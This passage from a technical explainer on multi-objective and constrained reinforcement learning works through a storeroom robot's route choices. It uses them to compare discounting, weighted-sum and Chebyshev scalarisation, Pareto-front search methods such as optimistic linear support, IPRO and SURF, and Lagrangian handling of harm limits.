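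With γ^T as the utility and γ = 0.9, the policy that is certain to finish in 10 steps scores higher than the unreliable one once the bonus exceeds 0.881. With a bonus of 0.5, the unreliable policy scores higher at the start, by 0.925 to 0.849. If the robot has already used six steps when it faces the same choice, both values of γ^T shrink to 53% of what they were while the bonus stays the same, and the reliable policy scores higher. The best choice therefore depends on both the time already spent and the robot's position. An agent that follows the criterion exactly has to keep a running total of its costs, which makes the planning problem larger.

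### Harm that comes late

Many constrained problems discount harm as well as time. Sohn and colleagues, for instance, describe the discounted sum of per-step costs as a popular form of constraint. At γ = 0.97, harm that occurs after 50 steps counts for only 22% of its full amount. If a robot breaks 10 units' worth of goods at that point, its discounted harm is 2.2, which satisfies a harm limit of 3 even though the owner still has to pay for all 10 units.

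An evaluation that adds up raw harm will then contradict the training figures, even if the algorithm worked correctly. The same happens with steady, low-level harm. A robot that causes 0.1 units of harm on each of 100 steps causes 10 units in total, but its discounted harm at γ = 0.97 is about 3.2. No single conversion factor corrects the mismatch, because its size depends on when the harm occurs. A designer can detect the mismatch by logging both totals during training, and avoid it by setting γ = 1 for harm in tasks that end.

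The timing of harm can also change which policies are supported. Suppose the robot's harm is spread evenly over each route, and the designer discounts both the step penalty and the harm at γ = 0.9. The fast route's harm falls from 10 to 8.6, and the middle route's from 4 to 2.6. The middle route was never best at this γ when harm was undiscounted, but it is now best for λ between about 0.51 and 0.63. If all the harm came on the first step, discounting would leave it unchanged, and the middle route would again not be best for any weight.

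A heavy harm penalty combined with discounting can also stop the robot from setting out. Suppose only the middle route is open. At γ = 0.97, its step penalty totals 8.75, and its undiscounted harm adds 4λ. Standing still forever gives a total penalty of 1/(1 − γ) = 33.3, so once λ is above about 6.1, the best policy is never to leave. Without discounting, the penalty for waiting would grow without limit, and the robot would set out at any value of λ.

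### Different discount factors for different objectives

One solution is to discount time but not harm, as in the route calculations above. More generally, Li and Czarnecki (2019), in *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning*, define a multi-objective problem with a separate discount factor for each objective, and observe that most of the literature assumes these factors are equal. Unequal factors remove this restriction but can make an agent abandon its own plans.

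Suppose the robot must cross 10 steps of empty corridor before it reaches the junction where the three routes begin. It scores the remaining time T as γ^T with γ = 0.9, leaves harm undiscounted, and uses λ = 0.03. At the corridor entrance, the careful route scores 0.065, the middle route 0.002 and the fast route −0.071, so the robot plans to take the careful route. At the junction, the scores are 0.185, 0.229 and 0.356, so it takes the fast route instead. Its choice changes because the benefit of finishing sooner is discounted less at the junction, while the harm counts the same at both points.

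*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example in which the agent ends up with the worst of the plans it considered. Each day the agent either works or plays. A day of play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, because its pleasure is mostly immediate. A day of work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted sums.

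| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But the agent faces the same table tomorrow, so it plays again, and it does this every day. As a result, it gets 1.00 when it could have had 3.20.

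Pitis proves that this is not a quirk of the numbers. He asks for a way of combining objectives that satisfies four conditions:

- Rational choice under risk: preferences follow the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the usual conditions for maximising expected utility.
- Dynamic consistency: what the agent prefers today for tomorrow is what it will prefer when tomorrow comes.
- Pareto indifference: if two options are equally good on every objective, they are equally good overall.
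- Generality: the method works for any set of individual preferences, and every objective can make a difference to the result.

No method can satisfy all four when the objectives may have different discount factors and preferences depend only on the present state. The first and third conditions require a weighted sum with fixed weights, by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. The first two require the combined value to follow the usual recursion, in which today's value is a reward plus a discount factor times tomorrow's value. For two objectives with weights w₁ and w₂, putting these results together gives

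w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ,

where γ is the discount factor of the combined preference. Since neither weight is zero, γ₁ and γ₂ must be equal, which contradicts the assumption that they may differ.

His remedy is to let the weights depend on what has already happened. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. If both weights start at 1, then after a day of play the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Working from then on scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing one more day first scores 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan. It needs to store only one extra number per objective. For the robot in the corridor, the remedy amounts to measuring time from the start of the run. By the junction, the weight on speed has fallen to 35% of its original value, and the careful route is still best.

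Pitis also explains why one might not want this solution. An agent that never departs from its first plan keeps following its first-day preferences, which is a problem if the people it serves change their minds or later generations take over. He proposes "historical discounting", which gradually moves the weights back towards current preferences. In his example, the agent comes to value occasional play, worth having once every ten days. When it ignores past weights, it plays for the first five days, and the plan is worth 2.635 as judged by its first-day preferences. When it keeps 90% of the past weights at each step, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, for a value of 3.105, close to the 3.200 that full commitment would give.

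How much the theorem matters depends on where the discount factors come from. If a designer chose them only to make training stable, the simplest solution is to make them equal. If they represent two people's actual preferences about delay, making them equal overrides at least one person's preference. Pitis leaves open whether some objective rate of time preference could justify overriding it. He also notes that philosophers and economists dispute some of the axioms, including dynamic consistency.

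### Measuring time without discounting

In a finite-horizon task, the designer sets γ = 1 and ends every run at a deadline. The remaining time has to be part of the state, because a route that takes 16 steps is useless with 5 left. The designer must also penalize missing the deadline. Suppose the storeroom robot has 12 steps and receives a penalty of 1 for each, but none for failing to arrive. Standing still then gives a total penalty of 12 and causes no harm, so it is the best policy for any λ above 0.8.

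Li and Czarnecki suggest replacing sums of rewards with events, each with its own time limit, such as "reach the goal within 12 steps" or "break a crate". An event scores 1 if it happens in time and 0 if it doesn't, so its average score is the probability that it happens in time. The robot's owner can then state directly how likely each event should be, without any discounting. The drawback is that arriving in 4 steps scores the same as arriving in 10, unless the designer adds another event with an earlier deadline.

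For a robot that makes one delivery after another, the natural measure is the long-run average reward per step. If each trip starts as soon as the last one ends, the fast route makes 0.25 deliveries and causes 2.5 units of harm per step. The middle route makes 0.1 deliveries and causes 0.4 units, and the careful route makes 0.0625 and causes none. If the robot maximises deliveries minus λ times harm, the middle route is best for λ between about 0.071 and 0.094. The average counts early and late harm equally, but it ignores any single delay, however long, so it suits a delivery service better than one urgent trip.

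Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, argue for a simple measure of completion time, a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal. They call such problems minimum-time tasks. Designers often avoid them because the reward is the same everywhere, so the agent can't use it to judge whether it is getting closer. In simulations of a two-jointed arm reaching for a target, Vasan and colleagues compared this reward with a "guiding" reward that rises as the arm gets closer and a "contact" reward of 1 for each step spent on the target. They trained 30 agents with each reward, using the same algorithm and settings.

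The minimum-time agents learned more slowly and less evenly than the agents trained on the guiding reward. Once trained, however, they reached the target about three times as fast in the easier version of the task and twice as fast in the harder one, and they stayed on it longer. Even when scored by the guiding reward, they matched the other agents in the easier version and beat them in the harder one. The other agents did poorly at the minimum-time task, but that comparison was less fair because the task ends only when the arm is almost at rest on the target, which their training had not required.

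Vasan and colleagues then trained four real robots from camera images, and all of them learned their tasks within a few hours. The main condition for success was that the untrained agent should sometimes reach the goal by chance, at least ten times in 20,000 steps as a rule of thumb. How often it did so depended on the time limit, after which the experimenters reset the robot. A reset did not end the task or erase the penalty accumulated so far, so giving up early was never scored like finishing early. With a limit of 100 steps and a penalty of 20 per reset, an agent that timed out three times and then reached the goal in 25 steps scored −385.

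Even in these experiments, Vasan and colleagues trained with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, although they define the goal as the undiscounted sum of rewards and plot undiscounted returns. At that setting, the discounted return of a 500-step run is only 1.1 lower than that of a 400-step run, while the undiscounted return is 100 lower. The shortest path is still the best one if every action has a certain outcome. When arrival times are uncertain, the algorithm may favour a policy that takes longer on average than another it could have learned, which would lower the plotted returns.

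## Can a weighted sum of objectives reach every good compromise?

The robot takes the route that minimizes steps plus λ times harm, where λ is the penalty weight. Whether some λ selects each worthwhile route depends on the shape of the Pareto front and on whether the robot may choose between routes at random. The geometry is easy to draw when γ = 1.

### The sliding line

If we plot steps, T, on the horizontal axis and harm, H, on the vertical axis, better results lie towards the bottom left. All results with the same total, T + λH, lie on a straight line with a slope of −1/λ. Lowering the total slides this line towards the bottom left without tilting it. The weighted sum selects the last result the line touches, because that result has the lowest total. A larger λ makes the line flatter, so the last result it touches has less harm.

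With the original figures, the middle route juts out towards the bottom left, so it has the lowest total when λ is between 1 and 1.5. Now suppose someone stacks more goods beside the middle route, raising its harm from 4 units to 6. Neither of the other two fixed routes dominates it, since the fast route does more harm and the careful route takes longer. But it has a lower total than the fast route only if λ is above 1.5, and a lower total than the careful route only if λ is below 1, so no weight makes it the best of the three.

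| Route | Total at λ = 0.8 | Total at λ = 1.2 | Total at λ = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (4 steps, 10 harm) | 12.0 | 16.0 | 20.0 |
| Middle, original (10 steps, 4 harm) | 13.2 | 14.8 | 16.4 |
| Middle, changed (10 steps, 6 harm) | 14.8 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| Careful (16 steps, 0 harm) | 16.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |

The straight line from the fast route to the careful route passes through the point at 10 steps and 5 units of harm. The original middle route lies below that line and is supported, meaning that some choice of weights selects it. The changed middle route lies above the line, in a dent in the front, so one of the two end routes has a better weighted sum whatever the weights.

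This doesn't matter if the user's own utility function is a weighted sum, because such a user would never prefer the changed middle route. This user needs only a finite set of results that includes a best one for every choice of weights, which *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) calls a convex coverage set. But an owner who can tolerate up to 7 units of harm per trip, and otherwise cares only about speed, would want the changed middle route, and a designer who searches with weighted sums could never offer it.

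### Choosing at random

The dent disappears if the robot may pick its route at random. A fair coin toss between the fast and careful routes averages 10 steps and 5 units of harm, which dominates the changed middle route. Other odds give the other points on the straight line between the two ends. The changed middle route is no longer on the Pareto front, so leaving it out is not a failure of the weighted sum.

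Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, study discounted processes with finitely many states and actions, where a run may start in any state. They prove that the average returns of all policies, including random ones, form a convex polytope (a solid with flat faces and no dents), and that each corner is the result of a policy that never randomises. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) concludes that if policies may randomise, solving the weighted-sum problem for every possible set of weights yields all the Pareto-optimal policies.

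*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, for problems scored by long-run averages, an optimal policy needs to mix at most K deterministic policies, where K is the number of objectives, so two are enough for two objectives. This holds for any utility function that rewards improvement on every objective.

All of this concerns averages, but in any single run the coin-tossing robot does either 10 units of harm or none. The owner who can absorb 7 units would find half the trips unacceptable on average, but would accept the changed middle route every time. In *Divide and Conquer*, Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025) say that people often prefer deterministic policies for safety, accountability and interpretability. The front for those policies can have dents.

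An agent with memory can sometimes alternate between options instead of choosing one by coin flip. Röpke and colleagues describe an agent that can either collect a package, for a reward of (3, 0), or deliver one, for (0, 3), and returns to the same state each time. Without memory, a deterministic agent always takes the same action, so its discounted return at γ = 0.9 is (30, 0) or (0, 30). An agent that remembers its last action can alternate and earn about (15.8, 14.2). Similarly, a robot that makes many trips could alternate between the fast and careful routes, which would guarantee an average of 5 units of harm per trip over every pair of trips, though not 5 units on each trip.

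### Why weights are awkward even without dents

Suppose the owner accepts random choice and wants a fair coin toss between the two routes, which gives an average harm of 5. The fast route has the lower total at λ = 1.19 and the careful route does at λ = 1.21, so a change of 0.02 in λ takes average harm from 10 to 0. At exactly 1.2, both routes and all mixtures of them have a total of 16, so minimizing the total doesn't single out the fair mixture. The owner can't reliably get this policy by adjusting λ, even though it is optimal at λ = 1.2, but could get it by setting a harm limit of 5.

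Weights also depend on units. If an engineer starts recording harm in tenths of a unit, the range of λ that selects the middle route drops from 1–1.5 to 0.1–0.15, and a robot still running at λ = 1.2 switches to the careful route. Li and colleagues warn that a reward on a much larger scale than the others can dominate the total even with a small weight.

One remedy is to divide each objective by its range on the front, here 12 steps and 10 units of harm. Equal weights on the rescaled objectives then correspond to λ = 1.2. But the designer has to know the extremes of the front first, and discovering a faster, more harmful route would change the ranges and therefore the λ that equal weights correspond to.

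### Chebyshev scalarisation

A non-linear rule can reach into a dent. Chebyshev scalarisation (also spelled Tchebycheff) measures how far a policy falls short of an ideal on each objective and minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

minimise over π: maxᵢ wᵢ |zᵢ* − Vᵢ(π)|

Here z* is the utopian point, which combines the best value of every objective, usually with a small margin added. Without the margin, the robot's utopian point is 4 steps and no harm. With weights of 0.5 each, the largest weighted shortfall is 5 for the fast route (from its 10 units of harm), 6 for the careful route (from its 12 extra steps), and 3 for the changed middle route. The middle route's is the smallest for any weight on time between 1/3 and 0.625.

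The rule also removes the jump along a straight edge. If the robot may mix the fast and careful routes, equal weights select a mixture with 54.5% fast runs, which averages about 9.5 steps and 5.5 units of harm. Raising the weight on time from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the share of fast runs by about one percentage point, whereas the same change in a weighted sum would either have no effect or switch routes entirely.

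Because only the largest shortfall counts, the rule can fail to notice waste. A route with 10 steps and 2 units of harm would tie with the changed middle route, since both are 6 steps slower than the ideal. The augmented version that Röpke and colleagues use breaks such ties by adding a small multiple of the sum. It measures improvement over a reference point r and is maximised:

s(v) = minⱼ λⱼ(vⱼ − rⱼ) + ρ Σⱼ λⱼ(vⱼ − rⱼ)

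In this formula each λⱼ rescales one objective, and ρ sets the strength of the tie-breaker.

The maximum also has sharp corners, which cause trouble for neural networks trained by following gradients. At any moment the gradient reflects only the worst objective, and it changes abruptly when another becomes the worst. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) rounds the corners off:

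minimise over π: μ log Σᵢ exp( wᵢ |zᵢ* − Vᵢ(π)| / μ )

When μ is small, the modified rule stays close to the original. At μ = 1 and equal weights, the fast, changed middle and careful routes score 5.01, 3.69 and 6.00, so the rule still picks the middle route, which has the lowest score. When μ is large, the rule behaves like a weighted sum and again can't reach the dent. For the robot with equal weights, the fast route scores better than the middle one once μ exceeds about 6.1.

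Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because standard algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which breaks a return into the next reward plus the value of what follows. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* (Van Moffaert and Nowé, 2014) explains that Chebyshev scores do not add up in this way, so the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge to the best policy. If the robot has already done 4 units of harm, another 4 would bring its shortfall to 8, but the estimates for its current square cover only future harm. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents a small problem with uncertain outcomes in which an agent using another non-linear rule prefers a policy even though an available alternative dominates it.

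The method can still do well in practice. In *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé tested it on Deep Sea Treasure with eleven weight settings. The Chebyshev agents found eight of the ten treasures, while the agents using weighted sums found only the nearest and the farthest.

### Training repeatedly with well-chosen weights

A user who wants to compare options needs the whole front, or at least the supported part of it. Training a separate policy for each of many weights is wasteful because most runs produce policies that earlier runs already found. Optimistic linear support avoids much of this waste by calculating the weights at which a new policy could still improve on the existing ones.

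For the original three routes, the search would start by training at the extremes, w = 1 and w = 0, where w is the weight on time and 1 − w is the weight on harm. This finds the fast and careful routes, which tie at w = 0.455 with a weighted total of 7.27. The weight at which they tie is called a corner weight, and it is where an undiscovered policy could improve most on the known ones. Training there finds the middle route, with a total of 6.73, and creates two new corner weights, at 0.5 and 0.4. Training at both finds nothing better, so the search ends after five runs, having found every supported route.

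When several corner weights remain untested, the algorithm first tries the one with the largest possible improvement, according to an optimistic bound calculated from the results so far. If the middle route does 6 units of harm, the search ends after three runs without reporting that route.

*Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mossalam, 2016) combined this search with deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each action from inputs such as images. The search does not depend on how each policy is trained, so *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) used it to take advantage of existing single-objective algorithms for running a grid.

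The result is a list of corners. With two objectives, joining neighbouring corners by straight lines gives the full front for random policies. Li and colleagues point out that with three or more objectives, working out which corners share a face is a substantial problem. Their algorithm needs a complete model of the environment. It solves for one corner, examines every policy that differs from it in a single state's action, keeps the neighbours that lie on the front, and repeats from each. This is enough because neighbouring corners almost always differ in the action for only one state.

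### Learning sets of results

Pareto Q-learning, which Van Moffaert and Nowé introduced in 2014, uses no weights. Ordinary Q-learning stores one number for each action in each state, the estimated return. Pareto Q-learning builds on White's equations and stores a set of undominated return vectors instead:

Q_set(s, a) = R(s, a) ⊕ γ ND(s, a)

R(s, a) is the average immediate reward, ND(s, a) is the set of undominated results available from the next state, and ⊕ means adding R to each member of the set. Suppose the robot is one harmless step away from the junction where the three routes begin, and γ = 1. The junction's set is {(−4, −10), (−10, −6), (−16, 0)}, so the set for stepping towards it is {(−5, −10), (−11, −6), (−17, 0)}. The changed middle route stays in the set because no other member dominates it.

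Van Moffaert and Nowé keep the two parts separate because the sets change during training as new vectors appear and others become dominated. If an algorithm stored only the totals, it would have no way to match each old vector with the new one that should update it. The robot also needs the separate parts to carry out a chosen plan. If it is aiming for (−11, −6), it takes the step, subtracts the reward it received, and then, at the junction, chooses the action whose set contains (−10, −6). It has to track its target this way because choosing just any undominated action at each square can produce a dominated route.

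The algorithm can need a lot of memory, because every entry in its table holds a set and the number of undominated plans can grow exponentially in long tasks. When outcomes are uncertain, it also has to estimate how often each next state occurs.

### A comparison in discrete environments

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, November 2025) compares weighted sums, Chebyshev scalarisation and Pareto Q-learning using the same software library. The first test was the concave version of Deep Sea Treasure at γ = 0.9. Shah and Jeewa trained the two scalarised methods separately at eleven evenly spaced weights, for 400,000 steps each, and averaged all results over ten seeds.

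| Method | Solutions found | Hypervolume | Sparsity | Average distance from the true front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 | 343.79 | 4.123 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 | 259.81 | 3.611 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 | 10.02 | 0.137 |
| True front | 10 | 801.84 | 8.76 | 0 |

The weighted sum found only the two extreme solutions, as expected from the geometry, but its hypervolume was still 97% of the maximum. Pareto Q-learning also converged sooner, after about 60,000 steps compared with 150,000 for the other methods.

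Pareto Q-learning found every treasure on the discounted Pareto front, although Shah and Jeewa count one as missing. That treasure is worth 24 and lies 13 steps away, so discounting at 0.9 reduces its value to 6.78. A treasure worth 16 lies only 9 steps away and keeps a value of 6.89. The nearer treasure is therefore better on both objectives, which excludes the one worth 24 from the front. The same calculation may explain why the Chebyshev agents of 2013, trained with the same discount factor, almost never went for the treasure worth 24.

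The drop from eight treasures found by Chebyshev scalarisation in 2013 to three in 2025 is harder to explain. In the earlier experiment, a single weight setting could yield six different treasures, which suggests that Van Moffaert and colleagues counted policies the agent passed through during training. Shah and Jeewa's scalarised agents found solutions and then lost them as training continued. Saving good policies as they appear would recover some of the lost solutions.

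Their second test was Four-Room, in which an agent collects three kinds of shape on its way to a goal. It has three objectives, its true front is unknown, and its table was too large for Pareto Q-learning. Shah and Jeewa ran 800,000 steps for each of 64 weight settings. This time the weighted sum did better, with a hypervolume of 71.4 against 49.0 and 12 solutions against 9 (their text gives 14 and 11). The two methods found entirely different solutions. Evidently, a method that can reach a dent in principle may still cover the front poorly when learning is imperfect.

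Shah and Jeewa recommend moving to algorithms that learn many policies at once. Their evidence comes from a single small environment whose front is concave throughout, which is the worst case for a weighted sum. They did not test optimistic linear support.

### One policy for every weight

A single network that takes the user's weights as an input can replace a separate policy for each set of weights. In each training run, the algorithm draws a set of weights, lets the agent act with them, and adjusts the network to raise that weighted sum. It can often use the same experience to update the network for other weights. The user can then enter any weights and get a policy without further training. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) is recent work on this approach.

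A network trained on weighted sums can still miss good compromises. With the changed middle route, the ideal network would switch abruptly from the fast route to the careful one at λ = 1.2, skipping the middle route. *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes two further problems. What the network learns for one set of weights can interfere with what it has learned for another, and it may produce dominated policies for weights it has not seen.

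Pareto Conditioned Networks, one of the methods that Röpke and colleagues tested, take the desired return as input instead of weights. A user could ask for 10 steps and 6 units of harm directly, whatever the shape of the front. The method was designed for deterministic environments.

### Splitting the search into constrained problems

Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), the algorithm that Röpke and colleagues propose in *Divide and Conquer*, finds unsupported policies by asking a series of questions of the form "is there a policy better than this point on every objective?" For the robot with the changed middle route, the search would run like this:

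1. Optimise each objective alone. This finds the fast and careful routes and shows that any other Pareto-optimal route must take between 4 and 16 steps and do between 0 and 10 units of harm.
2. Ask for a route that beats 16 steps and 10 units on both counts. The answer is the middle route, with 10 steps and 6 units.
3. Discard everything the middle route dominates. Also discard everything that would beat it on both counts, since such a route would have been the answer instead.
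4. Search the two boxes that remain, one with 4 to 10 steps and 6 to 10 units, the other with 10 to 16 steps and 0 to 6 units. Neither contains another route, so the search is over.

At every stage, the algorithm also gives a bound on how much better an undiscovered route could be than the nearest known one. After step 1, the difference is at most 10 on any objective, and after step 3 it is at most 6. Weighted sums give no such bound for the policies in a dent.

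The designer can answer each question by maximising the augmented Chebyshev score or by solving a constrained problem with the point's coordinates as limits. This takes a reasonable amount of computing for random policies in a small, known environment. The problem is NP-hard for deterministic policies with memory, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Röpke and colleagues therefore used adapted deep-learning algorithms, which can give wrong answers.

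Experiments on three tasks compared IPRO with GPI-LS, a strong method based on weighted sums. A method's error is again the shift its results would need to match every policy it missed. On Deep Sea Treasure, two of the three IPRO versions had no error, while GPI-LS averaged 5.2. On Minecart, whose front was designed to suit weighted sums, GPI-LS had an error of 0.42 and the best IPRO version 0.54. On a reaching task with four objectives, IPRO's error ranged from 2.8 to 15.0 depending on the learning algorithm it used, while GPI-LS's was 8.5. IPRO generally needed more experience because it learns one policy at a time.

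Liu and colleagues combine weights and constraints in a method called C-MORL. They first train a handful of policies with fixed weights. Then they pick out the policies with the widest gaps around them and extend each one in several directions, by improving one objective while requiring every other to keep at least a fraction β of its latest value:

maximise Gₗ subject to Gᵢ ≥ β Gᵢ(latest policy) for every other objective i

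With β = 0.9, a policy can give up at most a tenth of its return on the other objectives at each step, which moves it gradually along the front. The formula assumes positive returns. If the robot's harm return is −10, 90% of it is −9, so the policy must reduce harm immediately to meet the constraint.

C-MORL had the highest hypervolume on all ten benchmarks and the highest expected utility on nine. The hardest benchmark was a building-heating task with nine objectives, on which three of the five rival methods failed to finish within 100 hours. On a two-objective hopping robot, Liu and colleagues varied the number of initial policies while keeping the training budget fixed. Six initial policies did slightly better than three and clearly better than eleven, which left each policy with too little training.

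### Spacing policies evenly

Evenly spaced weights rarely give evenly spaced policies. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) compares the weight to a dial that moves a point along the front at an uneven speed. A small turn moves the point a long way in some places, while a large turn barely moves it in others.

They study policies that pay a penalty for departing from a reference policy, a common arrangement in language-model training. The penalty makes the policy partly random and turns sudden jumps into steep slopes. Suppose the robot has only the fast and careful routes, a reference policy that picks either with equal odds, and a penalty coefficient of 1. At a weight w on time, it then takes the fast route with probability

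p(w) = 1 / (1 + exp(10 − 22w)).

Of the eleven weights 0, 0.1, …, 1, only 0.4 and 0.5 give a real mixture of routes, with 23% and 73% fast runs. At each of the other nine, the robot takes the same route at least 96% of the time. To get 25%, 50% and 75% fast runs, the designer would need weights of about 0.405, 0.455 and 0.504.

SURF finds such weights automatically. Let s(w) be the distance travelled along the front as the weight goes from 0 to w. The fraction of the front covered is Φ(w) = s(w)/s(1), and the weights that divide the front into N equal parts are

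wₙ = Φ⁻¹(n/N), for n = 0, 1, …, N.

Since nobody knows Φ in advance, the algorithm starts with evenly spaced weights, trains each policy for a while, and measures the distances between neighbouring results. It uses these distances to estimate Φ, adjusts the weights accordingly, and continues training the same policies. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under their smoothness assumptions, the error in Φ shrinks steadily to a level proportional to 1/N².

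The table compares SURF with three other methods on the same training budget, over eight runs. It gives the ratio of the longest gap between neighbouring policies to the shortest, where 1 means perfectly even spacing. UMOD, like SURF, is designed for even coverage.

| Task | Even weights | Optimistic linear support | UMOD | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 17.16 | 26.85 | 2.41 | 1.45 |
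| Fishwood (fishing and gathering wood) | 1.75 | 2.49 | 2.14 | 1.12 |
| Mountain car (time and effort) | 74.96 | 9.47 | 10.28 | 3.75 |

On Deep Sea Treasure, SURF also had about twice the hypervolume of even weights, but on Fishwood the two were practically equal, so SURF improved only the spacing there. Merging the parameters of separately trained policies gave a nearly perfect spacing ratio of 1.04 on Deep Sea Treasure, but the merged policies fell short of the Pareto front, so even spacing is not enough by itself.

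Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, with half a billion parameters, to write Reddit post summaries that were both good and factually faithful. SURF raised hypervolume from 3.76 to 4.03 and cut the average gap ratio from 5.89 to 2.93, although the ratio varied widely between test batches.

The published version of SURF handles two objectives. With weighted sums, it spreads policies only over the part of the front that those sums can reach, but Jiang and colleagues report better spacing on two non-convex test fronts with Chebyshev scalarisation. Like sparsity, evenness depends on the units of each objective.

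### What remains costly

The number of weight combinations in a regular grid rises steeply with the number of objectives. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 combinations for two objectives, 66 for three and 43,758 for nine. The number of queries IPRO may need also rises steeply. If the designer divides each objective's range into ten parts, IPRO needs at most 19 queries for two objectives and at most 3,439 for four. Liu and colleagues avoid the grid, and their method's running time grows only in proportion to the number of objectives, but it isn't guaranteed to find the whole front.

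With deep networks, each of those questions or weights can require a full training run. Jiang and colleagues used a separate data-centre processor for each weight in their language-model experiment, and left out optimistic linear support and UMOD because both would have needed substantially more computing.

Local optima are harder to handle because they can go unnoticed. A policy is at a local optimum when no small change improves it, even though a very different policy would be better. The guarantees of optimistic linear support assume that every training run finds the best policy for its weights. If the run at w = 0.455 got stuck on the fast route, the search would stop with two routes, even though a weighted sum could reach a better one. IPRO can correct some of these errors, but only if a later run happens to find a policy in a region IPRO had ruled out. It then repeats the search from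 the point of the mistake.

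## When should safety be a limit instead of a penalty?

A limit usually makes more sense than a penalty when someone can say how much harm is tolerable, such as a legal dose of radiation or the load a shelf can bear, and nobody knows beforehand how much time each unit of safety will take. A penalty suits harm that matters in proportion to its amount, such as an electricity bill.

A fixed penalty and a fixed limit respond differently when the surroundings change. Suppose λ is 1.1 and the robot takes the middle route, which does 4 units of harm. Someone then stacks more goods beside that route, and its harm rises to 6. The totals are now 15 for the fast route, 16.6 for the middle and 16 for the careful, so the robot switches to the fast route, the most harmful of the three, and does 10 units. With a limit of 5 units on average, harm would have stayed at 5, and the shortest average trip within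 the limit would have lengthened from 9 steps to 10.

### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an ordinary decision process with one or more harm signals added, each with its own limit. With a single harm signal, the problem is

maximise over π: V_R(π) subject to V_H(π) ≤ d

where V_R(π) is the policy's expected task return, V_H(π) is its expected harm (here a positive number) and d is the limit. The designer has to decide whether V_H means raw or discounted harm, since the two can differ widely.

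For the storeroom robot, with γ = 1 and a limit of 5, the task is to minimise average steps while averaging at most 5 units of harm. The best policy is again to take the middle route five times in six and the fast route once in six, which averages 9 steps and exactly 5 units of harm. If the robot must always take the same route, its best choice is the middle one, which takes 10 steps and causes one unit less harm than the limit allows.

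### From a limit to a weight

The standard way to solve such a problem is to turn it back into a weighted sum and let the training process find the weight. The Lagrangian, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, combines both parts of the problem:

L(π, λ) = V_R(π) − λ (V_H(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to minimize L. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can raise λ without bound and push L towards minus infinity. If the policy stays below the limit, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves L equal to the task return. The policy with the highest L against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem.

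The Lagrangian method reverses the order by first finding the best policy for each fixed λ, then choosing the λ that makes this best score lowest. When λ is fixed, the term λd is constant, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can find the best policy by maximising reward minus λ times harm.

Reversing the order might have changed the answer. For the robot, each λ gives a lower bound on the average number of steps within the limit, namely the smallest value of T + λH − 5λ over the routes:

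- Fast: 4 + 5λ
- Middle: 10 − λ
- Careful: 16 − 5λ

At λ = 0.5 the smallest of these is 6.5, so no policy that respects the limit can average fewer than 6.5 steps. The bound is highest at λ = 1, where it reaches 9, the same average that the five-in-six mixture achieves. The difference between the highest bound and the best policy's average is called the duality gap, and here it is zero. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) cites a general proof that CMDPs have no duality gap, which is why the method finds the best policy given unlimited data. This result requires policies that can choose at random. If the robot must keep to one route, the bound is still 9 but the best it can do is 10.

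In training, the algorithm adjusts λ as it goes. Girstl and colleagues do so after every episode:

λ ← max(0, λ + α (C − d))

where C is the harm in that episode and α is a learning rate. Harm above the limit raises λ, and harm below it lowers λ.

Suppose α is 0.06, λ starts at 0, and the robot always takes the best route for the current λ. It first takes the fast route, where each trip exceeds the limit by 5 units and raises λ by 0.3. After four trips λ is 1.2 and the middle route is best. Each middle trip is 1 unit under the limit and lowers λ by 0.06, so after four of them λ is 0.96 and the fast route is best again. One fast trip raises λ to 1.26, and five middle trips bring it back to 0.96. The robot then keeps repeating this cycle, which has the right mixture of fast and middle trips.

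To get the mixture, the designer has to save policies during training and choose among them at random, or combine them into one policy. This is necessary because each policy in that sequence always takes the fast route or always takes the middle one, so stopping training would leave the robot with only one of the two routes.

### Why the final weight is the slope of the front

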